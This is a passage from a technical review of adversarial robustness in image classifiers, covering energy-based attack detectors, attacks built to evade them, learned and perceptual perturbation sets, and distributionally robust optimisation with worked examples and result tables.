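Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, measured the marginal energy of attacked images. They attacked an ordinary classifier on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of untargeted PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The attacked images had much lower energies than the natural ones, and the two distributions hardly overlapped. More steps lowered the energy further, even after accuracy had reached 0%, which is consistent with the gradient of the loss.

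This result contradicts the assumption behind many energy-based defences that attacked images are improbable. But it concerns the density implied by an ordinary classifier's logits, and ordinary training never fits that density to images. A separately trained energy model could still give the same attacked images a higher energy.

The finding suggests a simple detector, which needs no training and almost no extra computation:

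flag x as attacked if E(x) ≤ t.

Beadini and Masi chose the threshold t on a validation set, balancing missed attacks against false alarms. Energy detectors for unfamiliar images, such as photographs of objects outside the training classes, flag high energies instead of low ones.

| Data | Attack | ℓ∞ limit | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | PGD | 8/255 | 98.24% | 1.37% |
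| Imagenette | PGD | 16/255 | 99.6% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 8/255 | 98.38% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD | 8/255 | 85.45% | 1.19% |

Two older detectors caught 92.27% and 94.39% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 in another team's tests, but switching from PGD to APGD let about one attack in seven through. None of these attacks was designed to evade detection.

### High-Energy PGD

Beadini and Masi then designed an attack that does try. High-Energy PGD adds the marginal energy to the attacker's objective and maximises

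L(x + δ, y) + λE(x + δ), with λ = 1.2.

Substituting the two energies for the loss shows what this changes:

E(x,y) − E(x) + λE(x) = E(x,y) + (λ − 1)E(x).

At λ = 1 the marginal energy drops out of the objective, and the attack only raises the joint energy. At λ = 1.2 the objective also increases slightly with the marginal energy. In the three-class example with λ = 1.2, the objective is −2.43 for the original image, −3.20 for the attacked logits (2, 6, −1) and 3.62 for (−3.69, 0, −1). High-Energy PGD maximises this objective, so it would lead to the attack that lowers the correct logit rather than the one that lowers the marginal energy.

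On Imagenette, the energies of images altered by the new attack largely overlapped with those of natural images and stayed about the same however many steps the attack took. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 0%, only a little more slowly than under PGD. Beadini and Masi call the detector "worthless" against this attack, though they show the overlap in a histogram and give no detection rate.

An attack that does not target the marginal energy is about as effective as one that does. Zhu and colleagues had already tried λ = 1 on ordinary classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Raising only the joint energy reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for an attack on the full loss. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks reduced accuracy to 0.10% and 0.08% respectively. Low marginal energy is thus a by-product of maximising cross-entropy and is not necessary for an attack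 to succeed.

### Different attacks leave different energies

Some attacks do not lower the marginal energy, even when they were not designed to evade a detector. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) compared several such attacks on the CIFAR-10 test set, using an ordinary classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack had an ℓ2 limit, and the others had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

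| Attack | Aim | Marginal energy compared with natural images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Raise the cross-entropy | Much lower, almost no overlap |
| APGD | The same, with adaptive step sizes | Lower, with slight overlap |
| TRADES attack | Change the predicted probabilities | Lower |
| APGD-T | Reach a chosen wrong class | Higher |
| FAB | Find the smallest change that alters the label | Higher |
| CW | Raise a wrong logit above the correct one | About the same |
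| Square Attack | Raise the loss with random patches | About the same |

Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, only APGD leaves the low energies that Beadini and Masi's detector looks for.

Wang and colleagues had predicted the result for targeted attacks. To make the network predict a chosen class t, an attack lowers E(x,t) − E(x), and raising the marginal energy E(x) helps to do this. The results for APGD-T fit this prediction but may not test it, because AutoAttack's version of APGD-T maximises a ratio of logit differences instead of the cross-entropy. CW also uses the difference between two logits, but has no term that rewards raising a wrong logit far above the rest, which explains why its images keep ordinary energies.

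The TRADES attack is the one that TRADES uses during training. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the class probabilities for the attacked image x* differ from those for the original x. In energies, the divergence is

Σ p(k | x) · [ E(x*,k) − E(x,k) ] + E(x) − E(x*).

The attack lowered the marginal energy about as much as PGD did, but accuracy levelled off at around 35% instead of 0%. On some images, the correct class's logit increased. This is probably because the divergence also grows when the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so the attack can increase the divergence without causing a misclassification. An image can therefore have unusually low energy without fooling the classifier.

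### What happens to the gap in robust networks

Mirza and colleagues tracked the difference in marginal energy, E(x) − E(x*), between original and attacked training images during adversarial training. For most of a standard run, the two energies stayed close. Late in training the difference fell steeply, so attacked images had higher energies than their originals, whereas PGD attacks on an ordinary classifier lower the energy. Accuracy on attacked test images began to drop at the same time, a problem known as robust overfitting. With TRADES, the difference stayed almost constant and there was less overfitting.

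Mirza and colleagues attribute this to the divergence, which they think brings the two marginal energies together. The formula alone doesn't support that, because adding a constant to every logit of the attacked image lowers all its joint energies and its marginal energy by the same amount without changing the divergence. Any alignment must come indirectly, through the shared weights. They still used the pattern to design a new weighting of training images, one of several defences that build on this account.

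They also compared eight adversarially trained networks with robust accuracies between 49.25% and 70.69%. The more robust the network, the more closely the energy differences clustered around zero. This largely follows from robustness, because the marginal energy cannot change by more than the largest change in any logit, so a network whose logits hardly change under attack must have a small energy difference. A small energy difference does not imply robustness, however, because an attack can change an image's predicted class without changing its marginal energy.

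The shrinking gap makes attacks harder to detect with a threshold on the marginal energy in the networks that people would choose for their robustness. The clear separation that Beadini and Masi found came from ordinary classifiers, which any competent attack reduces to 0% accuracy.

### A detector trained on attacks

Instead of reading an energy from a finished classifier, one can train the energy to expose attacks. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. Detector k learns to tell real images of class k from images of other classes that an attacker has changed to resemble class k. If hₖ is its output and ℓ the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question, its training minimises

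average over x not in class k of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + average over x in class k of ℓ(hₖ(x), 1).

The training is asymmetrical because it attacks only images from other classes. Yin and colleagues treat the negative of the detector's logit as a joint energy E(x,k), which should be low for real images of class k and high for images from other classes, including attacked ones.

Two systems use the detectors. The integrated system labels an image with an ordinary classifier and rejects the image if that label's detector gives too low a score. The generative system uses no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, or equivalently the lowest energy, and rejects the image if that energy is too high. For both systems, rejecting an attacked image counts as handling it correctly.

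The evaluation was unusually careful for its time. The CIFAR-10 detectors, trained against 40-step attacks at 8/255, performed almost as well against 500-step attacks. The chance that the first detector scored a random real image above a random attacked one fell from 92.3% to 92.0%. Yin and colleagues also attacked the complete systems with losses designed for them. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that Yin's team "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defence to withstand the attacks they planned to run.

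They found that the weakness was in the attacker's loss. Against the integrated system, the original attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. But if the classifier predicts "dog", only the dog detector can reject the image, so raising the horse detector's score wastes part of the permitted change. Against the generative system, the attack raised the highest wrong-class score without comparing it with the correct one, so it could raise all ten scores equally without changing the prediction.

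Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t and ran PGD until the system predicted t by a small margin, then used the remaining steps to raise detector t's score. They did this for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 steps per class, and kept the best result. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, accuracy under attack changed as follows.

| System | Original attack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
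|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The generative system had seemed better than standard adversarial training but turned out to be worse, even though it could also reject images. Some of its robustness was real, since doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign of masked gradients. They suspected that the training objective was part of the problem, because it trains the wrong detectors to reject attacked images but never trains the correct detector to accept an attacked image of its own class.

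### What an energy threshold can detect

Another of the thirteen defences in the same study added random noise to an image and looked for unusual changes in the logits. Like Beadini and Masi's later threshold, it relied on traces left by standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues explained that PGD produces images that the model classifies with abnormally high confidence, while CW produces images abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. A detector can pick up these traces, but an attacker does not have to leave them.

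To leave neither, they took a natural image xₜ from another class and changed the attacked image x′ to minimise

‖ f(x′) − f(xₜ) ‖²,

the squared distance between the two sets of logits. The defence's makers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Its two versions now detected 17% and 10%, and when the attack also averaged over the noise they detected none, while the classifier was wrong every time.

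This attack applies to any energy threshold. If an attacked image has exactly the same logits as a natural image, it also has the same marginal energy and joint energies, so no rule based on these energies can separate the two images. In the three-class example, the attacker could aim for the logits (0, 2, −1) of a natural image from the second class, which again give a marginal energy of −2.17. Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to be much harder on adversarially trained classifiers, and left open how well detection would work there.

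A threshold on the classifier's marginal energy can therefore detect, with little computation, attacks that maximise the cross-entropy of an ordinary network and are not designed to evade the detector. It misses attacks such as CW even when they are not designed to evade it. Flagging high energies as well would catch some targeted attacks, but not those whose energies fall within the natural range.

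The most recent direct test supports the same conclusion. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors, again at ℓ∞ 8/255, by including each detector's own score in the attacker's objective. With the energy detector set to reject about 5% of clean images, 99.27% of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier also evaded the detector. The figures were 97.00% for images of house numbers and 99.93% for STL-10, another collection of photographs. The energy score follows earlier work on unfamiliar images, so the detector probably flagged high energies, the opposite of Beadini and Masi's rule.

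Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose a second network that checks the classifier's label and learns from attacks on both networks. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, 53.80% of attacks got past it. When they removed the adversarial training and kept the rest of the design, 99.80% did.

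## Energy functions as definitions of allowed perturbations, 2020–2026

Researchers can include an energy limit in the definition of an attack, rather than use a detector to check an image's energy afterwards. A changed photograph is then permitted only if it is still reasonably probable. Adversarial training and robustness tests would therefore concentrate on plausible images and ignore the pixel noise that fills most of a norm ball.

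### Limiting the energy

The simplest version lets an attacker replace the image x with x′ if

E(x′) ≤ E(x) + τ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The energy condition requires x′ to be at least exp(−τ) times as probable as x, or 37% as probable for τ = 1. Checking it does not require Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. Without the distance condition, every other probable photograph would count as a version of x.

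PGD has to move an image back into the permitted set after each step. For a norm ball this takes one line of arithmetic, but there is no such formula for the level set of a neural network. A practical attack would therefore turn the energy limit into a penalty and maximise

L(θ, x′, y) − λE(x′)

inside the ball of radius r. Each step follows ∇L − λ∇E, which combines a step of PGD with a Langevin step that has no noise. A fixed λ does not correspond to the same τ for every image, so the attacker has to raise λ when the final energy is too high and lower it when there is room to spare.

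### A two-dimensional example

Take images with only two values, u and v, which follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Up to a constant, their energy is

E(u, v) = u²/8 + 50v².

The points with E ≤ 2 form an ellipse that contains 86% of the data and reaches 4 units from the centre along u and 0.2 along v, which is two standard deviations in each direction. A ball of radius 1 has a slightly larger area but contains only about 38% of the data, because it reaches only half a standard deviation along u, though it reaches ten along v. The point (0, 1), on the ball's edge, has an energy of 50, so the centre is e⁵⁰ times as probable.

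Suppose the loss is u + v and the attacker starts at the centre. The worst point in the ball is (0.71, 0.71), which has an energy of 25 and a loss of 1.41. With the penalty and λ = 1, the attacker maximises u + v − E(u, v) and, if r is large enough, reaches (4, 0.01), almost exactly on the edge of the ellipse, where the loss is 4.01. An energy limit therefore rules out nearly all movement in the thin direction but permits much more in the wide one, so it doesn't simply weaken the attacker.

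### What can go wrong

An image can keep a low energy while its true label changes. If the points with positive u are cats and those with negative u are dogs, every cat in the ellipse has the same energy as its mirror-image dog. For example, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have the same energy. The norm ball has this problem too. Some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues classed as invalid looked convincingly like another class. An energy limit would probably allow those images, because a convincing picture of another class is probable and so has low energy.

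Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics behind adversarial training, calls any set over which it takes the worst case an uncertainty set. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, argued that every change in such a set should preserve the image's true class, and that a single norm limit cannot ensure this because some images lie much closer to another class than others do. They then dropped the requirement that changes preserve the class. They trained their classifier alongside a critic, a second network that tries to tell attacked images from real images of the class the attacker was aiming for. The classifier's loss falls when the critic fails, so training favours classifiers that an attacker can fool only by really changing the picture, for example by adding the top stroke that turns a 1 into a 7. They reported greater robustness than with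 adversarial training.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) count an image x′ made from an image of class y as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and y is still its most probable label under the true distribution. The second condition means that the true joint energy E(x′, y) must be lower than E(x′, y′) for every other class y′. Anyone who could check this would already have the best possible classifier, which picks the class with the lowest true joint energy, so researchers have to approximate the condition.

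The choice of energy function also matters, because a classifier's own marginal energy is often low at attacked points, so a limit on it would allow those points. Using the classifier's own energies in the penalty has the same problem. The objective becomes E(x′, y) − (1 + λ)E(x′), which rewards the attacker even more than the plain loss does for lowering the marginal energy.

A separately trained energy function avoids that, but it is reliable only near its training data. The attacker searches for points with high loss and low energy, so a good search will tend to find any nonsense images to which the model wrongly assigns low energy. In purification, long Langevin chains reached such regions even without an attacker, drifting towards oversaturated colours. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the model assigns high energy to images with ordinary fog or shadow, the allowed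 set excludes them and the measured robust accuracy goes up.

### Attacks along the data manifold

Most work on plausible perturbations avoids searching over an energy function by using a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The attacker changes the code instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the decoder can produce. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, their energy is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so a ball centred on zero contains exactly the codes up to some energy. In the example above, the decoder (z₁, z₂) → (2z₁, 0.1z₂) maps the ball of radius 2 onto the ellipse E ≤ 2.

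Researchers call the surface that a decoder traces out in the space of images a manifold, and an attack that stays on it an on-manifold attack. Stutz and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial examples stay near real images. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so that they knew the true manifold. They attacked a classifier with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original letter. The attack had moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold, which corresponds to the thin direction v.

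This does not contradict the low energies that attacked images have under an ordinary classifier, since nobody fitted those energies to the data.

For the on-manifold attack, they maximised

L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

where dec is the decoder and f the classifier. To protect the label they trained a separate decoder for each class, so that changing the code of a 5 could only produce what the decoder regarded as another 5. Such examples existed but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They showed changes that make sense to a person, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

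Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on these examples. Accuracy on clean test images improved a good deal for synthetic letters, especially with few training images, and less for handwritten characters. The benefit diminished for small images of clothing because the learned decoder fit the data less well. Robustness to ordinary attacks hardly changed. Across training sets of 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of the ℓ∞ attack was nearly independent of the test error, except for networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks. They concluded that robustness on the manifold is essentially ordinary generalisation, because adversarial examples on the manifold are images that could have appeared in the test set.

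Robustness gained by training on the worst points of the ellipse doesn't carry over to norm-ball attacks, because those points cover large movements along u but a norm-ball attack can move an input ten standard deviations along v, where the classifier has no training examples.

### Training on and off the manifold

The results of Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, show how complete the failure is on photographs. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 pictures from ten broad ImageNet categories. They then replaced each picture, and 7,200 test pictures, with the closest image that the generator could produce. All the images in the new collection therefore lie exactly on a known manifold. Their own method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds two worst-case losses:

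max over δ of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of L(f(g(w + λ)), y).

Here g is the generator, w the code of an image, δ a change of at most 4/255 to the pixels, and λ (not the penalty weight used earlier) a change of at most 0.02 to each number in the code. The table gives accuracy in per cent. None of the networks had trained on the fog or ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | On-manifold | Fog | ℓ2 |
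|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| Adversarial, pixels only | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 | 41.98 |
| Adversarial, codes only | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 | 5.92 |
| Adversarial, both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 | 51.36 |

Training on the manifold alone gave the best clean accuracy in this table but almost no protection inside the norm ball. Training on pixels alone gave little protection on the manifold. The combined method kept most of both kinds of protection, and did about ten points better than pixel training against fog and ℓ2 attacks. It did about one point worse than pixel training under the 50-step ℓ∞ attack, and about two points worse when an image had to survive all three ℓ∞ attacks tested.

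On the original photographs, which the generator cannot reproduce exactly, the pattern was similar but the cost was higher. The combined method scored 34.63% against the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 37.32% for pixel training, and 36.25% against fog, compared with 23.28%. It was also slightly worse against one unseen attack, which adds striped textures known as Gabor noise. (The paper's results for ℓ1 attacks on the photographs repeat those for the generated images exactly for all four adversarially trained networks, so they are probably a copying error.)

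These figures come from 50 steps of PGD at half the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, on a ten-class task. They can be used to compare the training methods with each other, but not with leaderboard results. Lin and colleagues also used one generator for all ten classes, so only the small limit on the codes keeps the label correct.

### Learning the set from examples

A generator trained on a whole collection of images learns how pictures in general vary. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, wanted a model of one particular kind of change, such as fog or a different light, which nobody can write down as a formula. Their method learns it from pairs, each consisting of an image x and a changed version x̃. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder looks at both images and compresses the difference into a code,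 and a decoder g rebuilds x̃ from the code and x. Afterwards the perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

with the codes shifted and rescaled so that they follow a standard normal distribution for each image. The attacker searches over z with PGD. Because the pairs come from real changes that leave the content alone, the data itself indicates which changes preserve the label.

Wong and Kolter proposed two properties by which to judge a learned set:

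- Necessary subset: for a real pair (x, x̃), the set contains some x′ within a small error δ of x̃.
- Sufficient likelihood: codes drawn at random from the set give x̃ a high average likelihood.

The necessary-subset property means that the set does not miss real changes, which justifies using the set for attacks. Sufficient likelihood justifies drawing random training images from it. Wong and Kolter proved that training the autoencoder well gives the set both properties. If the autoencoder's reconstructions have an average squared error of at most e, and a ball of radius r holds a share 1 − α of the normal distribution, then a slightly larger ball contains a code whose image has a squared error of at most e/(1 − α). For random codes, the bound is looser by a factor that grows exponentially with the radius and with the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the normal distribution.

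Both properties guard against a set that is too small, but they don't limit what else the set may contain. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this and give the example of a function with a tiny average and an arbitrarily high peak. The theorems therefore allow the decoder to produce an image with the wrong content at some code that the attacker finds. Wong and Kolter consider a set that is somewhat too large the safer mistake in a security test. This is less clear for training, because the classifier would have to learn wrong labels.

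Their main experiment used twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. They left out random noise because it resembles norm-ball perturbations. Balls with the radii in the table contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of real corrupted images. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give accuracy under a 50-step attack on the code.

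| Training | Clean | Corrupted | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Adversarial training on the learned set costs only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, much less than training on the ℓ∞ ball does. Most of the gain at the smaller radii comes from the set itself and not from the search for its worst points, since random samples do nearly as well. The search matters at the largest radius, where it adds twelve points. (The paper's text gives 17.8% for training on the corrupted images at the middle radius, but the table has 37.2% there and 17.8% at the largest.)

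The network trained on the ℓ∞ ball beats the one trained directly on corrupted images at all three radii, although its training included no corrupted images. Robustness can evidently carry over from the norm ball to the learned set. Whether any carries over in the opposite direction is unknown, because Wong and Kolter attacked their networks only inside the learned set, but the failure of on-manifold training suggests that little would.

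A repeat of the experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lights. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. At the full radius of 17, training on pictures under all 25 lights gave 27.1% accuracy under attack, and adversarial training gave 35.4%. Some of the attacked pictures at that radius had dark shadows that hid the objects, an excess that the two coverage properties do not prevent.

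### Guarantees inside a learned set

Another advantage of a latent ball is that existing methods for certified robustness apply to it. Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, the voting method that Yoon and colleagues had used on pixels, but added noise of strength σ to the latent code. The certified radius therefore limits changes to the code. With 10,000 noisy samples per image, the procedure has a 0.1% chance of certifying an image wrongly.

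With σ = 1.22, the system classified 94.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and it certified 66.1% at a radius of 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. With σ = 3.19, clean accuracy fell to 86.7%, and the system certified 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. The paper also lists 86.7% as the certified accuracy at 2.7 for this noise level. That figure may be a copying error, because it would mean that every correctly classified image was also certified at 2.7, which seems unlikely when only 39.4% were certified at 3.9.

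The meaning of a radius depends on the corruption, because each kind has its own range of code lengths. Corruptions with code lengths within 3.9 are mostly defocus blur and JPEG compression, while fog, frost and snow lie beyond 5. For the lighting task, the certified model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly and certified 12.4% at the radius that contains half of the real lighting changes.

The guarantee covers only the images the decoder generates. Wong and Kolter measured a small average error between these and the real images, but a classifier can still be certified for the decoder's version of a foggy photograph and misclassify the real one.

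### Perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aimed at all changes that people cannot see. They used a learned distance called LPIPS, which runs both images through a neural network and compares what happens inside it:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) lists the activations of all the layers after rescaling. Volunteers on a crowdwork site rated how visible seven kinds of attack were, and the distance agreed well with their ratings. The permitted set is d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

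A perceptual distance measures how similar a perturbed image x′ looks to the original x, whereas an energy measures how probable x′ is by itself. A photograph with faint pixel noise is improbable, but people do not notice the noise, so a perceptual set includes many of the images that an energy limit would exclude. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the perceptual set to contain nearly all of the usual norm-ball attacks.

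They built two attacks for this set, and both have counterparts in the energy version. One maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where L is the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. The penalty is zero until the image leaves the set, and the attack adjusts λ for each image. The same form would suit an energy limit, with E(x′) − E(x) − τ inside the maximum. The other attack is a version of PGD that corrects each step for the shape of the set. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, the step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L instead of along the gradient. For the Gaussian example, with φ measuring u and v in standard deviations, a loss of u + v would give a step 400 times as long along u as along v.

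Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the penalised attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet against five attacks it had not trained on: ℓ∞, ℓ2, small spatial distortions, recolouring and JPEG-based changes. The network withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. This is good evidence that training on a broader set of perturbations protects against a broader range of attacks, including the norm-ball attacks against which on-manifold training had failed.

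Within the perceptual set, the penalised attack reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy on the same 100 classes, using reportedly imperceptible changes. If that comparison includes the perceptually trained networks, they withstand five familiar attacks better than a thorough search of the set they trained on.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed the distance sometimes with the attacked classifier itself and sometimes with a different network. Using the attacked classifier raises the same doubt as using that classifier's energy, because the function that limits the attacker then depends on the network under attack.

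### Adversarial examples as samples from an energy

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, used an energy function of images directly. They did so to build an attack, not a defence. They treat adversarial examples for an image x as samples from a distribution

p(x′) ∝ exp(−c f(x′)) · exp(−E(x′)),

where f is small when the classifier predicts the attacker's target class, c sets the strength of the attack, and E is an energy function fitted around x. Langevin dynamics on c f(x′) + E(x′) produces the samples. Apart from the noise, this is the penalised attack from the beginning of the section, with 1/c in the place of λ.

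If E(x′) is a multiple of the squared distance ‖x′ − x‖², the formula gives an ordinary ℓ2 attack. An ℓ2 limit thus amounts to an energy function under which the plausible versions of an image are spread equally in all directions around it. Zhang and colleagues replaced this distribution with a learned one.

For handwritten digits, an energy-based model was trained on shifted, rotated, scaled and slightly warped copies of a single digit. A low-energy image resembles one of these copies, so it is close to the original digit and has the same label, as long as the chosen transformations preserve the label. Choosing the transformations makes human judgement part of the definition, much as Wong and Kolter's choice of pairs does.

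They made 1,800 adversarial digit images with each of several methods, setting the attack strength so that people still recognised about 90% of the digits. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. They used the first network to make the attacks, then tested the same images on the other two.

| Attack | People see the original digit | Adversarially trained network | Another adversarially trained network | Network with certified defence |
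|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.4 | 25.3 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Gaussian cloud | 89.3 | 30.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Spatial distortion | 90.1 | 29.4 | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Learned energy | 92.6 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 39.2 |

The 100% figure overstates the advantage, because the method discards samples that fail to fool the first network. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. The learned energy roughly doubles the success rate of the next best attack in one case and beats it by seven points in the other. These results don't violate the certified defence's guarantee, which covers a norm ball, because the changes go far outside it.

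For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues replaced the energy-based model with a pretrained diffusion model that they fine-tuned on the image being attacked. They used 1,000 photographs to attack an undefended network, then tested the altered photographs on other networks, three of which had adversarial training. People saw each altered photograph next to its original and had to pick the altered one, so a 50% error rate would mean they could not tell which was which. The comparison includes NCF and cAdv, two earlier attacks that tend to change an image's colours visibly.

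| Attack | People mistaken | Inception V3, defended | EfficientNet B7, defended | Inception-ResNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, c = 5 | 31.2% | 43.4% | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| Diffusion model, c = 20 | 25.4% | 51.4% | 44.2% | 46.5% |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 48.9% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| NCF | 2.6% | 61.1% | 50.3% | 53.3% |

NCF fools the defended networks most often, but almost everyone can see its changes. At c = 20 the new attack is slightly more successful than cAdv and harder to spot, though people still identified the altered photograph about three times out of four. They were not asked what the photographs showed, so this experiment, unlike the digit experiment, did not test whether the altered images kept their original labels.

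### Training on energy-limited images

None of these defences trains a classifier on images that satisfy E(x′) ≤ E(x) + τ. Stutz, Lin, and Wong and Kolter train on the output of decoders, and Laidlaw and colleagues use a perceptual distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on samples from their distribution as "a new form of adversarial training", but they did not try it. They expect training on images too far from the original data to lower ordinary accuracy, and they leave measuring the drop to later research.

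Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. The method trains or fine-tunes a generative model for each image it attacks, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. A single energy function for the whole set would take far less computing time, but it would no longer be centred on one image with a known label. The defender would again need another way to ensure that a probable image still shows the same thing as the original.

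## Sets of distributions built from learned densities, 2017–2026

In adversarial training, the attacker takes one photograph at a time and looks for its worst permitted version. Distributionally robust optimisation lets the adversary choose a whole probability distribution instead. The classifier's weights θ then solve

min over θ of [ max over Q in the ambiguity set of the average loss L(θ, x, y) when (x, y) comes from Q ],

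where the ambiguity set contains distributions close to the one behind the training data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

Adversarial training sets the same limit on the change to each image. An ambiguity set often limits only the average change, so the adversary can leave most images alone and change a few by much more. Some sets also let the adversary make difficult images more frequent without changing any pixels. A learned density can help define which distributions count as close to the data.

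### The worst distribution is an energy-based model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution q from a density p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ).

Consider all distributions q with a divergence of at most ρ, and write ℓ(x) for the classifier's loss at x. As with the energy limit on single images, a penalty can replace the hard limit. The adversary then maximises

Σ q(x) ℓ(x) − λ KL(q‖p).

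Define a new distribution q* by

q*(x) = p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/λ) / A, with A = Σ p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/λ).

Taking logarithms gives ℓ(x) = λ log(q*(x)/p(x)) + λ log A. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ log A − λ KL(q‖q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is at its maximum of zero when q equals q*. The worst distribution is therefore q*, which statisticians call an exponential tilt of p. If p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, then q* is an energy-based model with the energy

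E(x) − ℓ(x)/λ.

Suppose there are only three possible images and λ = 1.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| p · exp(loss) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 2.01 |
| Worst-case probability q* | 0.215 | 0.167 | 0.618 |
| Energy before the tilt | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Energy after the tilt | 0.36 | 0.61 | −0.70 |

The rarest image becomes the most common, and the average loss rises from 0.5 to 2.02. The divergence between q* and p is 0.84, so q* has the highest average loss of any distribution in a ball of that radius around p. A larger λ corresponds to a smaller ball. With λ = 3, the probabilities are about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, and the divergence is 0.07.

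Langevin dynamics can draw samples from q*. Each step follows ∇ℓ/λ − ∇E with added noise, as in the penalised attack on single images but without a ball around an original photograph. Because there is no original to supply the label, the energy has to cover images and labels together. A good joint energy E(x, y) keeps a picture of a dog labelled "cat" improbable even though the classifier's loss on that pair is high.

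### Images that the model considers impossible

If p gives an image no probability, any q that gives it some has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, so no Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius around p contains q. In the extreme case, p is the training set itself, with equal probability on each photograph and none on anything else. The ball then contains only reweighted versions of the training set, none of which include attacked images. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) cites a finding that sets of this type produce the same classifiers as ordinary training.

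An energy-based model gives every image some probability, so the divergence need not be infinite, but it can still be very large. In the earlier example, images have two values, u and v, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Moving the whole distribution by 0.5 in a direction with standard deviation σ gives a divergence of 0.5²/(2σ²), which is 0.03 along u and 12.5 along v. A ball of radius 0.84 therefore contains the distribution shifted along u but not the one shifted along v.

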